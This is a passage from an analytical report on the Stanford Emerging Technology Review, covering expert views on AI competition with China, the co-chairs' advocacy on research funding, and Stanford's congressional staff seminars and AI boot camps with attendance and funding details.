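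Rice is more sceptical of export controls than one might expect of a former national security adviser. She jokes on the podcast that people like her love them, but says they are "only good for a little while" against a country like China. She recalls that DeepSeek's success astonished national security officials but no computer scientists. She would rather see American models spread around the world, particularly in poorer countries where cheaper Chinese ones are gaining ground. She cites 5G as a precedent. Washington kept the Chinese supplier Huawei out of its closest allies' mobile networks, but Huawei won much of the rest of the world.

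Zegart worries more about surprise. According to Morgan's summary of her podcast with Colin Kahl, the government's blind spots could leave the country open to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival like China. At the January launch she cited DeepSeek as the kind of strategic surprise the government needs to avoid. If Rice is right that computer scientists saw DeepSeek coming, then the failure was in communication, and a programme that brings scientists and officials together is a sensible response. Widom's reported remarks at the launch were about education and biotechnology rather than China.

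### One race or several

The analysts on the Brookings podcast doubt that "race" is the right word. Chan said it oversimplifies what is happening. He argued that American labs are fixated on artificial general intelligence, while China mostly wants to use AI throughout its economy. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official now at MIT, said that racing is a real political and economic imperative in China but more of an after-the-fact justification for policy in the United States. The host, Ryan Hass, said the Trump administration uses the idea to defend its push for more energy production and its resistance to regulating AI companies.

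Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and national security organisations, and to shape the technology that other countries use. Kahl is Zegart's Stanford colleague and podcast host, so Stanford's experts do not all describe the competition in the same way. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, go further and question how real the race is. They compare the alarm over DeepSeek with the reaction to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957.

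The disagreement has practical consequences. If the goal is artificial general intelligence and compute determines who reaches it, the United States has a large advantage and should guard its chips. Chan expects the four biggest American cloud companies to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years. If widespread use matters more, price, energy and open-weight models are very important, and China is well placed. The AI chapter uses the word "race" but describes China much as Chan does. Rice also talks about winning, but gives much of her attention to adoption abroad.

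The co-chairs warn against naivety about Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property, but they call scientific cooperation with China essential for reducing shared dangers. Their examples are a disaster involving AI in nuclear command and control, and a conflict in space that damages civilian life. They point out that American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war, even while their countries' missiles were aimed at each other's cities.

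Others support this view. Chan recommends common safety protocols, partly because a criminal could combine American and Chinese models to get around the safeguards on each. Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when the Biden administration imposed its chip controls, wants to beat China on the technology while working with it on the risks (*Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue their own talks on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Liu and Widder.

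### Does the Review keep its own rule?

The co-chairs give practical reasons for leaving specific policy recommendations out of the Review. They write that Washington is full of reports whose recommendations were forgotten or overtaken by events. Because expert knowledge is scarcer than opinion, they argue, a reference work should be more useful to successive generations of policymakers. Individual faculty members may say what they think should happen, but the collective report is for "informing, not advocating". The Stanford Emerging Technology Review records that Zegart told the audience at the 2025 launch that the Review's only request of Washington was "how can we help?"

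The passage on export controls follows the rule. The contributors set out the options, explain why controls may lose their effect and leave the decision to the reader. The foreword treats research funding quite differently. The co-chairs call the federal government the only funder capable of making large, risky investments in basic science, lament the cuts and write of an "urgent need" to ensure that universities can keep making discoveries. They also say that recruiting and keeping the brightest people from abroad has never mattered more. They name no bill, budget figure or type of visa, but any congressional aide could tell how they want Congress to vote.

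Stanford would benefit from both policies, since it competes for federal grants and recruits students and faculty from abroad. The co-chairs are open about representing a university, and they admit that universities must restore civic discourse and regain the public's trust. But they do not state how much federal money Stanford receives, and they hardly discuss the case against their position. One objection is that researchers publish most basic research openly, so Chinese companies can use discoveries that American taxpayers paid for. The co-chairs could answer that the people who do the research are worth more than the papers, but they do not make this argument.

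The foreword also comes close to what its signatories argue elsewhere. It cites the DeepSeek study as evidence about talent, and in a Stanford HAI policy brief, Zegart and Johnston use the same study to urge policymakers to compete for the world's best AI researchers. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution, Zegart and her colleague Elizabeth Economy recommend better maths teaching in schools, a national computing infrastructure for universities and stronger partnerships with allies. The rule allows Zegart to make these recommendations in her own name, but the foreword leads readers towards much the same conclusions.

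The best defence of the foreword is that it makes no specific recommendations, which are all the rule forbids. Its three authors signed it, so nobody should mistake it for the findings of the AI faculty. Their interest in research funding doesn't make them wrong, either. Chan has no obvious stake in Stanford's budget and still wants more compute for academic researchers, and at the 2026 launch a Republican senator listed basic research funding among the choices that would decide whether America keeps its lead. It would also be strange to explain ten fields of science to Congress without mentioning who funds them.

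I find this defence convincing about the subject but less so about how the co-chairs handle it. They wrote a good opinion piece and put it at the front of a reference book. They could instead have reported the decline in funding, disclosed Stanford's interest and set out the main arguments over what to do, much as the AI chapter's contributors do for export controls.

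## How the Review reaches Washington, and what is known of its effect

Many of the Review's intended readers probably first encounter its content in a talk. Its experts brief officials, present each edition in Washington and teach congressional staff on the Stanford campus. There is good evidence of whom they reach, but much less evidence of what those people do differently afterwards.

### Briefings and launches

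In the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2026), the co-chairs write that over the previous year its experts briefed senior leaders in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense Departments and the intelligence community. The Hoover Institution also mentions roundtables with journalists and representatives of allied countries, and workshops with technology industry leaders. Its announcement doesn't specify how many briefings there were, which officials attended or how much of the time was spent on AI.

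The Review's Washington launches have moved closer to the centre of Congress. The first, in January 2024, was at Hoover's office in the city. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, hosted the second on Capitol Hill, according to the Review. The third was in the Capitol itself on 28 January 2026, with one senator from each party.

The Hoover Institution reports that Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, spoke about the remarkable progress across fields and the large sums the government is spending to study the security challenges of AI and quantum computing. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said continued American leadership was "within our grasp" if the country made the right choices on regulation, talent, immigration and funding for basic research. Most of his list matches the co-chairs' foreword, but he may well have held these views before he saw the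 report.

Rice repeated to the same audience that the Review makes no recommendations, but the panellists offered their own. Steven Koonin, a Hoover senior fellow, argued for a big role for nuclear power, and Fei-Fei Li asked teachers, journalists and policymakers not to be too negative about AI.

Widom said that when she began discussing the project with officials in Washington two years earlier, about a third of their questions concerned AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, and she urged people to read the biotechnology chapter too. Her figure is an impression, and it reflects Washington's interests more than the Review's influence. Still, it suggests that most of the demand is for the AI chapter, which is one of ten and goes out of date fastest.

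### A day at Stanford

The Review has its own one-day seminar for congressional staff. The Hoover Institution invites applications from mid- to senior-level staff who work on technology, science, commerce or national security. It doesn't accept congressional fellows, because it wants permanent staff. Participants get free flights, ground transport and meals. They visit laboratories and learn the Review's key findings. They also discuss the themes of the co-chairs' foreword, which are American leadership in innovation, the role of universities and the risks to both.

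A disclosure filed with the House Committee on Ethics (2024) describes one of these days, held on 30 May 2024. Sixteen staff attended, nine from the Senate and seven from the House. They included aides to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and to the Senate Commerce Committee. Zegart spent an hour on the report's origins and common themes, and Rice and Widom gave an hour-long keynote after lunch. The other sessions were ninety-minute visits to three laboratories, on aeronautics and astronautics, robotics, and synthetic biology. No session was specifically about AI. Hoover paid $1,343 for one House aide's trip, including two nights in a hotel.

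Hoover also includes the Review in its general programme for congressional staff. Zegart presented the new edition for an hour to a group of nineteen in April 2025, according to the House Committee on Ethics' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). She gave another one-hour session that August. The committee's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for that trip lists twenty participants, including the House Speaker's chief speechwriter. Both programmes lasted two days and also covered inflation, school reform and foreign policy.

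These three events had 55 places in all, and one Senate committee aide took two of them. The attendees were a small share of the thousands of people who work for Congress, but many were legislative directors or senior committee staff, who have more say than most over what a bill contains.

### Boot camps older than the Review

Stanford was teaching congressional staff about technology long before the Review existed. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits Amy Zegart, Herbert Lin and Russell Wald with founding the university's first congressional boot camp in 2014. Hoover held one on cyber issues and AI in 2019. Zegart and Lin now lead the Review. Wald, who used to manage government affairs at Hoover, is executive director of HAI. Some of the Review's goodwill in Congress probably dates from those courses.

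HAI runs a separate three-day boot camp that covers only AI. It began in August 2022, more than three months before Rice announced the Review. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff and their travel, used travel disclosures to count participants in the boot camp's first three years. The 2026 row in the table below comes from the staff biographies in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it shows who was due to attend.

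| Year | Staff | Republican | Democratic | Party not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| 2023 | 32 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 2026 | 24 | 10 | 11 | 3 |

For 2025, the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* lists eight participants from the House but doesn't cover Senate staff. In every year with a full count, the two parties have been almost evenly represented. The first boot camp cost Stanford $51,349, or about $2,140 a person, according to LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*.

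The two programmes are easy to confuse because they share so many teachers. Rice and Zegart were on HAI's programme in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Li, Manning and Reuel, the three Stanford contributors credited in the Review's 2026 AI chapter, were also on it in 2025. The boot camp that year had sessions on data, chips, safety, AI agents and regulation. A congressional aide who wanted to learn about AI from the chapter's contributors would have done much better there than at the Review's 2024 seminar.

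This overlap also complicates the Review's account of its own reach. The co-chairs write that its experts "organized and participated in" dozens of Stanford programmes, including boot camps on AI, biotechnology and emerging technologies in general. That wording covers events that other parts of Stanford ran. Hoover's biotechnology programme is also separate from the Review's seminar. According to the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for the February 2026 session, eight House staff attended, two of whom had been at HAI's boot camp six months earlier. Adding up the attendance at these events would therefore overstate how many people Stanford has taught.

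### The Tech Futures Lab and the question of money

On 10 February 2026, the Hoover Institution (2026) announced a $2.5 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation to its Technology Policy Accelerator for a new Tech Futures Lab, which Zegart and Lin lead. The lab is to run war games and other exercises in which researchers, investors, executives and officials work through possible futures and look for technological surprises that could hurt the United States. Maria Langan-Riekhof, who is helping develop the lab, once led the CIA's Red Cell, a unit set up after the 9/11 attacks to challenge the agency's assumptions.

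Hoover says the lab will "complement and build on" the Review. Unlike the Review, the lab can propose policy, and Zegart said it would develop "policy steps" to reduce the risks it identifies. She also complained that fear, herd thinking and "evidence-free conjecture" too often drive discussion of technology risk. The grant also supports Tech Track II, an annual meeting of officials, technology executives and academics that Zegart chairs with H.R. McMaster, a retired general at Hoover.

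Hoover did not say in its announcement that any of the Hewlett money goes to the Review, and it isn't clear who pays for the report. Hoover named no donor and gave no budget when it released the 2026 edition. The House forms show that Hoover paid for the staff trips, but not who pays for the editors, the research assistants or the faculty's time. A short public list of funders would be an easy improvement for a programme that wants officials to trust its account of ten industries.

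HAI's 2026 booklet identifies the chair of the Hewlett Foundation's board as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor and HAI senior fellow who was due to speak at that year's boot camp. This doesn't suggest anything improper about the grant, but it means Hewlett is not a fully independent judge of Stanford's work.

### Access and influence

The evidence that the Review reaches policymakers is fairly strong. Outsiders can check the attendance lists, and senators from both parties have given the Review their time. Some Senate offices have taken part more than once. An adviser to Todd Young attended the 2024 seminar nine months before Young helped host a launch, and one of McCormick's advisers was due to attend HAI's boot camp seven months after McCormick spoke in the Capitol. But for the briefings, which involve the most senior people, the only public evidence is the organisers'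 own account.

Signs of the Review's influence would include a member of Congress drawing on it in a hearing, a bill or agency document citing it, or a mention by the Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan reports for members. A brief web search found no hearings or Research Service reports that cite the Review, but this is weak evidence that it lacks influence, because the search could easily have missed a footnote or a line in a transcript. Hoover's 2026 announcement is stronger evidence. Hoover has good reason to advertise a success, yet it listed briefings, boot camps and roundtables but no law, hearing or agency decision that the Review had helped to shape.

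HAI's 2026 boot camp illustrates why attendance may not lead to influence. One participant, an aide to Representative Jay Obernolte, works on bills for a national AI framework and is the sort of person Stanford would want to teach. But Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released their draft of nearly 270 pages in June, two months before the boot camp, so whatever the aide learned in August could affect only later versions.

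A different Hoover programme offers a clearer case of influence. The chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee recently completed a Hoover fellowship for veterans and, according to HAI's booklet, used it to develop the framework for the committee's Applied Policy Lab. There is no comparable public example for the Review.

The Review's effect is hard to trace partly because it is a primer that makes no recommendations. A think tank that proposes a tax credit can check whether Congress enacts it, but if a Stanford seminar leads an aide to ask a chip company a better question, nobody will cite the report. The organisers could still learn something by testing participants before and after a seminar, or by asking them a year later what they had used. Without such evidence, the claim that the Review improves policy is plausible but unproven.

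### Who should teach Congress?

The main objection to this kind of teaching is that Congress shouldn't depend on it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how Congress relies on company briefings because it lacks technical staff. In the article, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asks why Congress leans on the technology industry for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

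From 1972 until the 1990s, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders and cost $22 million a year when it closed. A politically balanced board of legislators approved its work. The Review covers some of the same ground, but Stanford chooses the topics and the teachers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now has a technology team of more than 100 people, which Kosar calls "better than nothing".

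Critics also worry about who pays for congressional staff to travel. Moore (2025) reported in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that House and Senate aides spent part of their August recess on sponsored trips to conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. Watchdog groups, which might have offered another view, were typically missing from the agendas.

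Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reported that Johns Hopkins and Princeton were also running AI sessions for congressional staff, and that universities considered themselves well placed to explain the technology and help lawmakers set limits on it. In its paperwork for HAI's 2025 boot camp, Stanford told the House ethics committee that it was the "sole sponsor" and that its faculty would teach staff to think critically about AI.

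That is a good answer to the charge that companies buy the trips, but companies still get to speak to the staff. The House form allows a sponsor that employs lobbyists to pay only for a one-day event, unless the sponsor is a university. HAI can therefore host staff for three days and invite industry speakers. In 2025 these included Google's global head of AI policy, OpenAI's chief financial officer and Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The 2026 programme listed Perault again, along with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was due to share the keynote dinner with Rice and Li. In the Transformer article, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation uses Nvidia as his example of a company that has expertise but also a commercial interest in the rules. Academics taught most of the boot camp's sessions, including those on privacy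 and governance, so staff also heard other views.

This criticism applies to HAI much more than to the Review. Every speaker on the agenda of the Review's 2024 seminar was from Stanford. But some of the Review's people have business ties. They include D'Amico, with his space start-ups; Li, who runs the AI company World Labs; and John Hennessy, who chairs the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

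Stanford's stake in research funding is a more direct problem for the Review, because congressional staff hear the foreword's case for universities at its seminar. HAI's directors similarly tell staff in their 2026 welcome note that lasting leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". They may be right, but staff should also hear the case from someone who doesn't work at a university.
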